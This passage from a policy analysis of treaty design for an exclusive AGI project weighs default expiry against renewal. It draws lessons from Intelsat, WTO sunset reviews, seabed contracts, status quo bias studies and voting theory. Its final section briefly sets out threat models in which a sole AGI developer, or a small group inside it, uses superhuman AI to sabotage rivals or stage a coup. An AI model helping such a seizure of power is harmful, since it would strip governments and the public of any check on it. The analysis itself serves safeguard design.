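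The private systems were larger than most of the earlier ones. Intelsat estimated that PanAmSat, an American company, could cost it up to 0.9% of its revenue requirements between 1987 and 1992, and approved the first use of the company's satellite. Astra, a television satellite based in Luxembourg, could take 3.1% of projected revenue, and almost 27% of revenue from television. Its sponsors argued that much of this traffic would not exist without Astra. The Director General instead counted all of Astra's projected international traffic as a loss to Intelsat, but still concluded that the harm was not significant. Hadar points out that the agreement set no numerical threshold for "significant", so the sponsors could win approval even though their argument about the traffic was rejected. With Astra included, the approved rivals would together cost Intelsat 6.7% of its projected revenue.

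The only negative finding came in 1989, when Intelsat's board concluded that Orion, a system sponsored by the United States and Britain, would cause significant economic harm by diverting traffic and revenue. Both governments disagreed. The American side argued that Orion would enlarge the market and that its promise not to connect to the public telephone network would protect Intelsat. Orion went ahead, and by 1996 the OECD listed it among existing private systems.

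In 1990 the Assembly changed the rule for systems that stayed out of the public telephone network. It would generally deem them harmless, without any economic assessment, if their international services used no more than 30 standard transponders (the relay units on a satellite). Intelsat derived this limit from the Orion case, whose sponsors had planned to use 33. A year after its only negative finding, Intelsat therefore presumed that a system about nine-tenths of Orion's size would do no significant harm.

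Intelsat's monopoly did not last much longer. From the early 1990s, undersea fibre-optic cables, which Article XIV(d) did not cover, carried more American international calls than satellites. In 2001 the organisation transferred its satellites to a private company, and amendments to the treaty took effect on 30 November 2004. The remaining intergovernmental body had no satellite business that a rival could harm.

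### Why the formal burden had so little effect

Intelsat's findings were only recommendations, so a member that consulted properly could reject them without breaking the rules. In a 1984 memorandum cited by Hadar, the Director General treated skipping the consultation, or starting it too late to change the plans, as a breach of the treaty. The American offer to the Europeans had carried a stronger sanction, because a negative finding could have lost them a launch. That sanction lost its force once Europe had its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in December 1979.

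The voters also had reasons to be lenient. More than twenty governments took part in the first European system, and others were planning their own systems or wanted to use another's. A government that voted to block a neighbour's satellite might later need that neighbour's vote. Sponsors needed many supporters under a two-thirds rule, but regional systems already had many among their participating governments.

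Procedure also came to favour approval. From 1987 the Assembly let its board and the Director General decide certain urgent requests, and later some routine ones. They could only approve requests and had to refer any other case upwards, so an approval could be quick, while a refusal needed a meeting of the full Assembly.

The approval rate still makes the rule look weaker than it was, because the burden of proof influenced what sponsors proposed even though it hardly ever stopped them. Indonesia agreed to specific technical measures before Intelsat approved its Palapa satellites, and the private companies promised to stay out of the telephone network, which was Intelsat's main market. Some governments may also have dropped plans that they did not expect to defend successfully.

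An AGI treaty that licensed outside developers could fail in the same way, through a series of small exceptions. Members might approve ten training runs that each looked harmless but together restarted the race the ban was meant to prevent. The drafter could cap the total computation that licensed outsiders may use, define terms such as "significant" numerically, and add a sentence on split votes: "If a finding of safety does not receive two-thirds of the votes, the members have refused the licence."

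### Anti-dumping duties after five years

Intelsat's rule put the burden of proof on newcomers, whereas a rule in international trade law puts it, at least on paper, on those who want a protection to continue. A government may impose an anti-dumping duty, an extra tariff, when foreign companies export goods for less than they charge at home and this injures domestic producers. Before 1995, such duties could last indefinitely.

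Article 11.3 of the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement requires governments to end each anti-dumping duty after five years, unless a review finds that dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur without it. In 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, described this as a mandatory rule with an exception. It read "likely" as "probable", so officials cannot extend a duty just by finding that dumping might resume.

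The article also lets a duty remain in force during a review, which normally takes up to a year. A request made just before the deadline can therefore extend a duty into a sixth year, even if the review ends in termination. An AGI treaty with the same provision would expire by default only if nobody asked for a review, and the project would always have a reason to ask for one.

In the United States, whether a duty continues depends heavily on whether the protected industry takes part in the review. The Department of Commerce automatically opens a review of every duty, and if no domestic producer responds, it must revoke the duty within 90 days. In a case that reached the Appellate Body in 2004, Argentina submitted figures showing that Commerce had found dumping likely to continue or recur in every review in which domestic producers took part.

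Fewer duties continued than Commerce would have kept, because a separate agency, the US International Trade Commission, also decides whether injury is likely and has ended some of them. Others have lasted a very long time. American officials were still renewing a 1978 duty on Japanese steel strand for reinforcing concrete more than forty years later.

Selection explains part of the 100%. Producers who no longer need a duty, or expect to lose, have little reason to pay lawyers for a review. Many foreign exporters don't respond, especially those that have left the American market, so Commerce hears mainly from the side that wants to keep the duty.

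Commerce's guidelines explain more of it, because three of the four possible histories supported continuing the duty. If dumping had continued despite the duty, Commerce would normally find that it was likely to go on. If imports had stopped altogether, or if dumping had stopped but imports had fallen sharply, Commerce would normally find that the exporters could not sell in America without dumping. Exporters had a good chance of ending the duty only if they had stopped dumping and kept up their sales while paying it.

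These inferences have some basis, since a duty that works may be the only reason dumping has stopped. But they make it very hard to end a successful measure. The WTO panel in Argentina's case took the 100% figure as evidence that Commerce treated its guidelines as conclusive. The Appellate Body reversed this finding because the panel had not examined the reasoning in individual reviews. A very high continuation rate should prompt a closer look at how officials decide, but it cannot show by itself that they ignored the evidence.

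An exclusive AGI developer could argue for renewal whether or not a dangerous accident happened during its term. After an accident, it could argue that the technology was still too risky for others to develop. If there had been none, it could credit the monopoly and warn against ending it. The members can guard against this by agreeing at the start of each term which findings will count against renewal. For example, inspectors might have detected every test violation in a series of trials, or two independent teams might have reproduced the project's methods for controlling its models.

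### Exclusive contracts on the seabed

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, grants exclusive rights more like those of an AGI project. A contractor receives the sole right for 15 years to explore a defined area for certain minerals. It must then either apply to start mining or obtain an extension. Each extension can last up to five years.

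A 1994 agreement on how to implement the seabed part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets the test for an extension. A contractor qualifies if it has tried in good faith to follow its plan but reasons beyond its control kept it from finishing preparations for mining, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The contractor has to supply the evidence, most of which concerns its own work and costs.

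An expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, examines each application and advises the Authority's Council of 36 states. The 1994 agreement's voting rule for plans of work strongly favours approval. If the Commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority, including a majority in each of the groups of states that make up the Council. If the Council takes no decision within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

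If all 36 members vote, it takes 24 votes to block a recommended plan, so 13 supporters are always enough to save it. Without a favourable recommendation, the Council may still approve a plan, but only through its ordinary procedure for matters of substance. The contractor therefore has to persuade the Commission, after which the burden shifts to opponents, who need two-thirds of the Council. A contract that formally ends after 15 years can therefore continue if the Council does not act.

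The seven original contractors, backed by governments including those of China, France, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea, signed their contracts in 2001 and 2002. The Council granted all seven a first extension in 2016 and 2017, and a second in 2021 and 2022. The second extensions ran to 2026 for six of the contractors and to 2027 for India's, about 25 years after the contracts began.

The results don't show that the Council was careless, since contractors could point to unfavourable metal markets and to the Authority's own failure to finish its rules for commercial mining, and both fit the wording of the test. An exploration contract also does limited harm while it lasts. For an AGI treaty, the danger is a test that lets members use their own delays to justify an extension. If exclusivity could continue because no inspectorate was ready to supervise outside developers, members that profited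 from the monopoly could prolong it by never funding an inspectorate.

### An AGI developer that holds the evidence

In each of these regimes, people outside the protected organisation had some of the evidence. Intelsat's rivals knew their own business plans, and foreign exporters know their own prices. An exclusive AGI developer would hold most of the evidence on both sides of the question, because it alone would have run the most advanced models, recorded their failures and tested ways to control them. A government that wanted to end the ban would have to rely on the developer's records or on experiments that the ban prohibited.

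The duty to produce evidence should therefore fall on the project, regardless of which side has to persuade the voters. A clause might read: "Eighteen months before each deadline, the project shall give the assessors all safety tests, incident reports and security reports from the current term, including tests that it stopped early." Without the requirement to include stopped tests, the project could abandon an evaluation that was going badly and report only the ones it completed. A continuous duty to report incidents would also make it harder to alter the record shortly before a vote.

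Publishing some of this material, such as details of a model's ability to design weapons or of weaknesses in the project's security, could help the people the ban is meant to stop. The project could give such material to a small group of assessors with security clearance, who would publish their conclusions and keep the details in a secret annex. Governments would then have to trust the assessors on the most important points, so the method of appointing them would matter almost as much as the evidence.

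The assessors should not depend on the project for their jobs or budget. Members that favour renewal and members that oppose it could each choose half of the assessors. The assessors would need direct access to the models to repeat the project's tests and run their own. They should also be free to report that the evidence does not settle a question, because the duty to persuade exists to decide such cases.

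Expert advice can be overridden, as it was in 1982 when Intelsat's Assembly adopted a finding of no significant harm that the Director General would not support. An AGI treaty could give the assessors' report more weight by letting it change the voting rule, as a recommendation from the seabed Commission does. For example, renewal might take a simple majority if the assessors found that outside development was still too dangerous, and two-thirds if they did not. Governments would then fight much harder over who was appointed as an assessor.

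The treaty also needs a rule for evidence that is never produced. When one side withholds evidence under its control without a good reason, courts often assume that the evidence would have hurt that side, which is called an adverse inference. Likewise, if the project refused to release its tests of an inspection method, the assessors could presume that the method worked.

Trade law shows the danger of drawing such inferences too broadly. American rules once treated an exporter that did not respond properly to a sunset review as having waived its right to take part, and they required Commerce to find that this exporter was likely to dump. In Argentina's case, the Appellate Body ruled against these provisions because they could lead Commerce to base a conclusion about a whole country's exports on assumptions instead of evidence. The United States changed its regulations in 2005. For an AGI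 project, the inference should likewise cover only the fact that the missing evidence concerns. A project's refusal to release inspection tests is a reason to presume that inspections work, but it is little evidence of whether an outside developer could control its own models.

A more serious difficulty is that ending the ban because the project had hidden evidence could harm everyone, including countries that had no say in the project's conduct. In a private lawsuit, the loss falls on the party that hid the evidence. The hidden evidence might even show that outside development was extremely dangerous. Using an adverse inference to lift the ban would then punish the project by exposing the public to the danger that the ban was supposed to prevent.

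The members could get around this because exclusivity has two parts, the project's right to train new models and the ban on everyone else. If the project withheld evidence, they could suspend its right to train, replace its managers or stop its profit payments, and leave the ban in force. Some of these sanctions would hurt the founding governments as investors, giving them a reason to make the project cooperate. A sanction that required a further two-thirds vote would be much weaker, because the United States could block it under Forethought's voting weights.

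The treaty could divide the burden of proof in the same way. The project would have to show that its own next models were safe enough to train, and anyone who wanted the ban lifted would have to show that inspectors could supervise outside developers. If neither side succeeded, all frontier development would stop until one of them did. The project would have a strong reason to disclose what it knew about its own models, but it could still withhold evidence that helped its rivals, so the disclosure duty would have to cover both the safety of its models and the supervision of outside developers.

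## Allowing for bias toward the existing arrangement

By the first renewal vote, exclusivity will have been in force for years, and some members may support it mainly because they are used to it. This is status quo bias, a preference for the existing arrangement beyond what its merits explain. It would favour exclusivity under either default, because even if exclusivity expires by default, members will see the monopoly as the existing arrangement and open development as the change.

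A drafter who expects members to be biased toward the existing arrangement may want to compensate, for example with a higher renewal threshold. But members can also have good reasons to keep what they have. If they aren't biased, the correction makes a wrongful lapse more likely, in which exclusivity ends even though keeping it would have been better.

### Four reasons for the same vote

Suppose a delegation votes to keep exclusivity even though its own experts rate a licensing system slightly higher. It may be biased toward the existing arrangement, or it may be cautious, because governments can lift a ban next year but can't recall a model that others have already copied. It may want to avoid the costs of switching, such as hiring inspectors and moving staff. It may also be bargaining, since a member favoured by the default can hold out for a payment whatever it thinks of the monopoly.

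| Possible reason | Test case | Result that points to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo bias | Two groups of experts compare the same options for an invented treaty, with all switching costs paid. Only one group learns which option is in force. | The group that knows prefers the monopoly, and the other prefers licensing. |
| Sensible caution | Inspectors prove in trials that they can detect secret training runs. | The delegation changes its vote. |
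| Switching costs | Other members offer to pay for the inspectors and the staff moves. | The delegation changes its vote. |
| Bargaining advantage | Other members grant an unrelated concession that the delegation wanted. | The delegation changes its vote without any new evidence. |

Reversing the starting point also helps to distinguish bias from caution. If licensing were already in force, a delegation that fears the technology itself would vote to introduce exclusivity, while one biased toward the existing arrangement would vote to keep licensing.

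### Experiments on individuals

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire of hypothetical decisions. Some students were told that one of the options was the current policy, while others saw the same options without that label. In one question, a safety commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When none of the four options was labelled, 18% of students picked a 70–30 split. That share was 52% when the 70–30 split was labelled as the current policy and 16% when another split was. Most effects were smaller, but 17 of the 24 options in the four-option questions followed the same pattern.

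Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated from the pooled answers that a candidate who would tie a two-way election if neither candidate were labelled the incumbent would win it by 59% to 41% as the incumbent. Their equations multiply each option's unlabelled support by 0.83, then add 17 percentage points for the existing option.

Applied to a renewal clause, the equations imply that a two-thirds vote to renew would pass if 60% of voters preferred exclusivity in an unlabelled comparison. A two-thirds vote to terminate would pass only if 80% preferred ending it. The bias would be worth about seven points at a renewal vote and 14 at a termination vote. The difference arises because the bias helps unpopular options most. The figures come from students' answers to a questionnaire, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how governments would vote.

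The bias can also affect numbers in a treaty, such as the compute threshold. Samuelson and Zeckhauser told students how much water a previous commissioner had allocated to a town, then asked them to set the allocation during a drought. The average was 153,000 acre-feet when the earlier figure was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. The students' allocations shifted toward the earlier figure, though they also responded to the other information they had.

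In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of the questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans, following plans they had registered in advance. They found the bias in three questions, most strongly in the one about the safety budget, but little sign of it in the fourth, about the colour of a car. They suggest that changing the colour of an ordered car costs almost nothing and involves little uncertainty, whereas participants might have imagined costs or risks in the other questions. If so, the experiments partly measured ordinary caution.

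Real decisions are even harder to interpret. Only about 3% of Harvard's employees changed health plans each year, but the rest might have been satisfied with theirs. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore compared longer-serving employees with newcomers of the same age, who had no existing plan. Among people aged 52 to 61, half of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with a quarter of recent joiners. The gap could reflect bias, but also reluctance to lose a familiar doctor by leaving Blue Cross. When a cheaper Blue Cross plan appeared that still let patients choose their doctor, 466 employees moved to it from the traditional plan in one year. Part of the loyalty to the old plan was probably a wish to keep the same doctor, rather than bias.

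*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared the same choice under opt-in and opt-out rules. In yes-or-no decisions, making an option the default raised its share by 27 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 datasets, unclear in ten and negative in two.

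People may stay with a default because they take it as a recommendation, find it easier to leave alone, or feel they already have it. Jachimowicz and colleagues had coders rate each study for these three causes. Default effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or an existing arrangement. Ease made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it.

All three causes would favour exclusivity under a default-continue rule, but they would conflict under a default-expire rule. Members would be attached to the exclusivity they already had, but the treaty would seem to recommend ending it, and letting it end would take no effort. Default-expire may therefore offset some of the attachment to the monopoly, though nobody can tell how much from studies of pension plans and consumer purchases.

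### Politicians and government delegations

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether experienced decision-makers resist the bias. Elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers varied which plan they presented as the status quo.

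According to the study's *Supporting Materials*, 67% of 377 politicians and 64% of 4,375 citizens chose the status quo plan. If the label had no effect, both figures would have been about 50%. The margins of error overlap, so the safer conclusion is that holding office did not visibly protect politicians from the bias, although Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians hold to the status quo more than citizens do. The politicians' figure fell from 70% to 65% in versions of the question that implied more public accountability, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

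Another task resembles a request to renew a disappointing project. In the scenario, a government had invested $500 million in a loan programme that returned less than planned, and officials wanted another $100 million to extend it. Among politicians, 84% supported the extension, as did 71% of citizens. But the officials predicted that it would recover all the money, so supporting it was not obviously a mistake. Politicians were also no more willing to continue after a $200 million shortfall (81%) than after a $50 million one (86%), which is hard to explain if they supported the extension because of past losses.

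None of these experiments tested delegations acting on instructions. Delegates who vote as their government orders can't act on a personal bias, but the officials and ministers who write the orders can. Written analysis and disagreement between ministries might correct that bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected organisations to strengthen it instead, because they add their own pressure to continue and because people who have publicly defended a policy have a stake in it.

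Governments also have a form of inertia that doesn't come from psychological bias. If ministers can't agree on new instructions, their delegation may repeat its old position or abstain. Repeating the old position favours exclusivity, while abstaining favours the default if the treaty sets its voting threshold as a share of all votes held.

Bias toward the existing arrangement should matter most among members with little at stake, since Samuelson and Zeckhauser found it weaker when people strongly preferred one option. In Forethought's project, these members might be countries with small reserved shares. The United States has much more at stake and would more likely follow its interests. Because it can veto decisions that need a two-thirds vote, bias among the small members might change few outcomes.

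### Unknown winners

In a majority vote, even unbiased voters can reject a change that would benefit most of them if they don't know in advance whether they will be among the winners. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik proved this in *Resistance to Reform* (1991), a study of why governments fail to adopt good economic policies.

Suppose 11 countries, with one vote each, are deciding whether to replace exclusivity with licensing. Four have strong AI companies and know they will gain. The other seven know that licensed developers will settle in three of them and take business from the remaining four, but nobody knows which three.

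| Countries | Effect of licensing on each | Vote before the change | Vote if they knew the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with strong AI companies | +5 | For | For |
| Three that will attract developers | +3 | Against | For |
| Four that will lose business | −4 | Against | Against |

Each of the seven has a three-in-seven chance of gaining 3 and a four-in-seven chance of losing 4, for an average loss of 1. All seven therefore vote against licensing, and it fails by 7 to 4. Yet licensing would have benefited seven of the 11 countries, the four that voted for it and three that voted against it, and produced a total gain of 13.

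If licensing began anyway, the three countries that gained from it would discover this and vote to keep it. Fernandez and Rodrik show that this uncertainty favours existing policies over time. Voters may adopt a change that looks good and repeal it if most of them turn out to lose, but they never discover that a change they rejected would have helped them.

With a simple majority, the seven countries would preserve exclusivity under either default. If renewal took two-thirds of the votes, they would be one vote short of the required eight, and exclusivity would end. If licensing then replaced it, most members would be better off. But the threshold would block the same majority whether it was mistaken or correct, so it would also end exclusivity when licensing harmed most members.

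Compensation targets the problem more directly. The four certain winners gain a total of 20 and could pay 16 to the four countries that turn out to lose, covering their losses in full. The seven uncertain countries would then have nothing to lose and would vote for licensing. But they might not trust the promise, because after the change the seven winners could outvote the four losers and stop the payments. The four certain winners would have to place the money with a third party before the vote.

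Members may also misjudge a change because they expect everyone else to carry on as before. Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, asked participants to choose between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would improve overall welfare. A reform resembling a corrective tax won only 27.5% support. Adding incentives designed to attract even voters with mistaken expectations raised support to 41.7%. Delegates could make a similar mistake if they judged licensing by how developers behave now, ignoring how needing a licence would change that behaviour.

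### Sunset laws in the American states

Supporters of default-expire rules hope a deadline will overcome inertia by forcing a decision. American states have tried this since 1976, when Colorado passed the first general sunset law. Under such a law, listed agencies close on a set date unless the legislature renews them, usually after a review. The campaign group Common Cause promoted the idea, and 36 states had adopted it by 1981.

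Legislatures renewed most of the agencies they reviewed. Those they ended were mostly minor, such as boards that licensed small occupations.

Many legislators concluded that the reviews took too much time and money. They also heard mainly from the agencies and the occupations those agencies regulated, much as officials in anti-dumping reviews hear mainly from protected producers. North Carolina repealed its law in 1981. By 1990 about a dozen states, including New Hampshire and Wyoming, had repealed or suspended theirs.

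The survival of most agencies doesn't prove that legislatures kept them out of inertia, since many may have deserved to continue. Loyalty to a health plan doesn't prove bias for the same reason. The number of closures doesn't prove that sunset laws worked either, since legislatures also abolish agencies without them. A fair test would compare similar agencies in states with and without these laws.

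The best defence of the reviews is that they improve agencies without ending them. Texas has had its system since 1977 and abolished only about 40 agencies outright in the first four decades. But in recent decades its legislature has adopted roughly four-fifths of the changes its Sunset Advisory Commission recommended. Typical changes include adding members of the public to licensing boards and merging overlapping agencies. Some of these changes might have happened anyway.

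A regular review could produce similar improvements in an AGI project, and members could require one under either default. Expiry gives the legislature a further reason to act, because it has to pass a bill to keep the agency and can attach the reforms to it. But legislators can also use that bill to win something unrelated. In 2017 Texas had to renew its Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Dan Patrick, who controlled the state Senate's agenda as lieutenant governor, held back the renewal bill to force a special session on property taxes and transgender people's use of bathrooms. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the board in August. Nobody had wanted to stop licensing doctors, so the deadline gave Patrick leverage without overcoming any inertia about the board.

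### Checking members' judgments

Warning delegates about status quo bias is unlikely to be enough. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained their results to the students they had tested, most accepted the general pattern but doubted that it applied to them. The treaty would do better to require procedures that make members justify the existing terms.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for bias toward the existing arrangement in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad considers whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. If they think so, they have to explain why the present value happens to be about right. If they can't, bias is a likely explanation for their view.

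The test works well for a compute threshold. Suppose a member thinks that raising a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²⁸ would be too dangerous and that lowering it to 10²⁶ would be too restrictive. Negotiators chose the figure years earlier, for different chips and training methods, so it would be a coincidence if it were still the best one. The member might have a good answer, such as that inspectors can't reliably detect smaller runs, and the test only requires the member to give it.

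There is no obvious way to change exclusivity in the opposite direction, so it is better to ask whether members would grant it afresh. They would imagine that licensed companies were already developing AGI and decide whether to replace them with a monopoly. They should also assume that the project's data centres already exist, because otherwise they might refuse only because of the construction costs.

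A member can refuse to create a monopoly in that imagined world and still consistently vote to renew the real one. A ban might achieve little if several companies already had the relevant knowledge, but the existing ban may have kept companies from acquiring it. The exercise is useful if members write down which differences between the two situations justify their vote. The fact that the project already exists would not be enough, but the fact that outsiders do not yet know how to build these models could be.

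Members can also compare complete written alternatives before they vote. Evidence from organ donation suggests that requiring an explicit choice weakens the effect of a default. In an experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 42% of people agreed to donate when the default was not to donate, and 82% agreed when the default was to donate. When people had to choose, 79% agreed, close to the rate under the donation default. Requiring a choice therefore revealed a preference for donating that the non-donation default had hidden.

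A clause might read: "Six months before the vote, the assessors shall publish the full text of the present terms and of no more than two alternatives. For each, they shall estimate the risks, the costs and the effect on every member over the next five years." The limit on alternatives matters because a long list helps the existing option. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that an incumbent facing three equally popular challengers would get 38.5% of the vote and each challenger 20.5%.

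Neutral wording can't hide which text is already in force, so some bias will remain. Estimates for each member can't identify winners nobody can predict, but they can correct mistakes about who gains if the assessors publish them before governments write their delegates' instructions.

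## Choosing the default and the threshold

Even good estimates will leave members unsure whether exclusivity is still worth keeping, but a drafter can decide how sure they must be. That threshold depends on how much harm a wrongful lapse would do compared with a wrongful continuation, in which exclusivity continues although ending it would have been better.

### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that exclusivity is still worth keeping, *C* the cost of a wrongful continuation and *L* the cost of a wrongful lapse. Members who keep exclusivity are wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so their expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Members who end it are wrong with probability *p*, at an expected cost of *pL*. Keeping it is at least as good when *pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

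*p* ≥ *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Cost of wrongful continuation to cost of wrongful lapse | Keep exclusivity if *p* is at least |
|---|---|
| 9:1 | 90% |
| 1:1 | 50% |
| 1:9 | 10% |

Suppose a government is 60% sure that exclusivity is worth keeping. If wrongly keeping it is nine times as bad as wrongly ending it, the government should vote to end it, because the expected harm is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 from keeping it and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from ending it. With either of the other ratios, it should vote to keep it. Two governments can therefore agree on the evidence and still vote differently if they weigh the two errors differently, and further safety tests would not resolve their disagreement.

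The same formula helps to choose the default. If the members never meet, they add no information, so the best default depends on what the drafter believes beforehand. If the drafter thinks exclusivity is as likely as not to be worth keeping, it should expire by default when wrongful continuation would do more harm than wrongful lapse, and continue by default when the reverse is true. A drafter who is 80% confident that exclusivity will still be worth keeping should choose expiry only if wrongful continuation would do more than four times as much harm. This calculation leaves out the bargaining power that each default gives to particular members, which could outweigh a small difference in expected harm.

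### From probabilities to votes

Members' votes can also be evidence about *p*. Suppose nine members have one vote each and share the same goal, but may misjudge the facts. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the odds are even before they vote.

A member is 7/3 times as likely to favour renewal when renewal is right as when it is wrong. Each vote for renewal therefore multiplies the odds that exclusivity is worth keeping by 7/3, and each vote against divides them by 7/3, so opposing votes cancel. A 5–4 vote for renewal has a net majority of one, which makes *p* 70%. A 6–3 vote has a net majority of three, so the odds are (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, and *p* is about 93%.

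If wrongful continuation is nine times worse than wrongful lapse, *p* has to reach 90%, so renewal needs six of the nine votes. If wrongful lapse is nine times worse, members should end exclusivity only when they are 90% sure it is no longer worth keeping, so termination needs six votes. If the mistakes are equally bad, five votes are enough to renew or to terminate. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives the general version of this result, in which the best threshold depends on the members' ability, their number and any initial bias toward the status quo.

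We can check the choice of six by calculating how often each threshold would lead to a mistake. In the last column below, a wrongful continuation counts as a loss of 9 and a wrongful lapse as a loss of 1.

| Votes needed to renew | Chance of lapse if exclusivity is worth keeping | Chance of continuation if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 10% | 10% | 0.49 |
| Six | 27% | 2.5% | 0.25 |
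| Seven | 54% | 0.4% | 0.29 |

A threshold of six votes gives the lowest expected loss, but exclusivity then lapses in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have continued. A drafter who chooses this threshold accepts many of these less harmful mistakes to avoid a few more harmful ones, in which exclusivity continues when it should have lapsed.

The number of votes needed depends on how accurate the members are and how confident they are at the start. At 60% accuracy, a 7–2 vote makes *p* only 88%, so the side that has to be 90% sure needs eight votes. At 55%, even a unanimous vote makes *p* only 86%. At 90%, a simple majority is enough. With 70% accuracy and wrongful continuation nine times as bad as wrongful expiry, members who begin 80% confident in exclusivity need five votes to renew, while members who begin 20% confident need seven.

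The calculation requires a lead of three votes, whatever the number of members. In an assembly of 99 equally accurate and independent members, a 51–48 vote would justify renewal as well as a 6–3 vote among nine. The formula therefore supports a two-thirds threshold for nine members, but not for many more. A drafter who wants two-thirds in a large assembly needs another reason, such as doubt that the votes are independent.

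### Shared sources, interests and strategy

Most members of an AGI project would rely on the same few reports, so their votes would not be independent. If three delegations follow each of three reports, and each report is right 70% of the time, a 6–3 vote reflects two reports against one. That makes *p* 70%, the same as a 5–4 vote among independent members. Only a unanimous vote would reach 90%. If all nine rely on the project's own report, even a unanimous vote is no stronger evidence than that one report. A higher threshold can't make up for the missing evidence, so independent assessors would help more.

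Members also vote in their own interests. If three of the nine have strong AI companies and always vote to end exclusivity, only the other six votes carry information. With wrongful continuation nine times worse than wrongful termination, renewal is justified when five of those six favour it, so the right threshold is five of nine. If the three instead profit from the monopoly and always vote to renew, the right threshold is eight. A drafter who expects both kinds of member can't know whether to raise or lower the threshold.

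Weighted voting makes the inference harder still. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) studies committees whose members share the same aims but differ in ability. In later work, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich note that weighting opinions by competence can always produce the best decision. Forethought instead weights votes by investment. If the United States and eight other members were the only voters, and the others were each right 70% of the time, the United States would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time for its competence to justify 52% of the votes.

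High thresholds can also change how members vote. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed this for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that so many others can't be wrong, and vote to convict too. If every juror reasons this way, a unanimous verdict becomes much weaker evidence of guilt.

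By their method, if renewal requires a unanimous vote of the nine members and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, a delegation with evidence against renewal would vote for it anyway about 77% of the time. Exclusivity would continue in 20% of the cases where it should end, and lapse in 48% of the cases where it should continue. Under simple majority, both figures would be 10%. Here, unanimity makes both mistakes more common, including wrongful renewal, which it was supposed to prevent.

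Peter Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, adds mistrials and discussion among jurors to the model. Jurors who want the same outcome can then share what they know before they vote, and honest voting is reasonable much more often. Delegations would talk before a renewal vote too, but those with opposing interests would have reason to mislead each other. Choosing the best threshold may be another safeguard. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich found in 2002 that voting on one's own information under a qualified majority is rational only if the threshold is the best available one. In the earlier example, with a threshold of six votes out of nine, a member whose vote decides the result does best by voting honestly.

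Other research assumes that everyone votes for their own interests. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that can take an irreversible step now or postpone it and vote once more. Lifting the ban would be irreversible if outsiders kept what they learned. The members know whether they would gain today but not whether they would gain tomorrow. If each has an even chance of gaining and good and bad projects are equally common, the best threshold for taking the step is between 64% and 67%, regardless of the group's size.

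Requiring a supermajority blocks more of the steps that would do more harm than good. It can also encourage members to approve a good step early. A member who would lose from the step today but probably gain from it later may vote for it now, because the same threshold could block it next time. Messner and Polborn thus give a reason for requiring about two-thirds to end exclusivity, provided that the members can still end it later.

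The argument is stronger when the vote recurs indefinitely. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, compare a reversible choice, remaining in a union, with an irreversible one, leaving it. Under simple majority rule, voters can choose to leave too quickly even when everyone would be better off never leaving. If they expect the others to vote to leave soon anyway, they see little long-run difference between the options and vote for whatever helps them today. A high enough threshold for leaving removes this expectation. In a simple case of the model, the share of voters who would gain from leaving at once is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% in each period. The best threshold is then 59% if voters care half as much about each period as about the one before, and 76% if they care 90% as much.

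Fernandez and Rodrik found the opposite bias, in which majorities favor an existing policy. They assumed that voters could repeal a reform that turned out badly. If nobody can restore exclusivity once it ends, voters lose that protection, and a simple majority may end exclusivity too quickly. Moldovanu and Rosar also find that, for an irreversible choice, a threshold that is too low can do much more harm than one that is too high. A drafter can use that result only after deciding which choice is irreversible, and advocates of the two defaults disagree about that.

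### The case for expiry by default

The main argument for default-expire is that a monopoly on AGI could become impossible to remove. It has four premises:

1. A sole AGI developer could gain more power than its members can check.
2. Its power would grow the longer exclusivity lasted.
3. Past some point, the members could no longer remove it by a vote.
4. They would not recognise that point reliably in advance.

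The conclusion is that exclusivity should end on a date set beforehand unless the members choose to renew it.

For the first premise, Forethought speculates that the first project to reach superintelligence might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army and sabotage anyone else's attempt to catch up. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group inside a project, such as senior officials, could use exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack to prepare a coup. A ban on outside development makes this easier because nobody else has comparable systems for defence.

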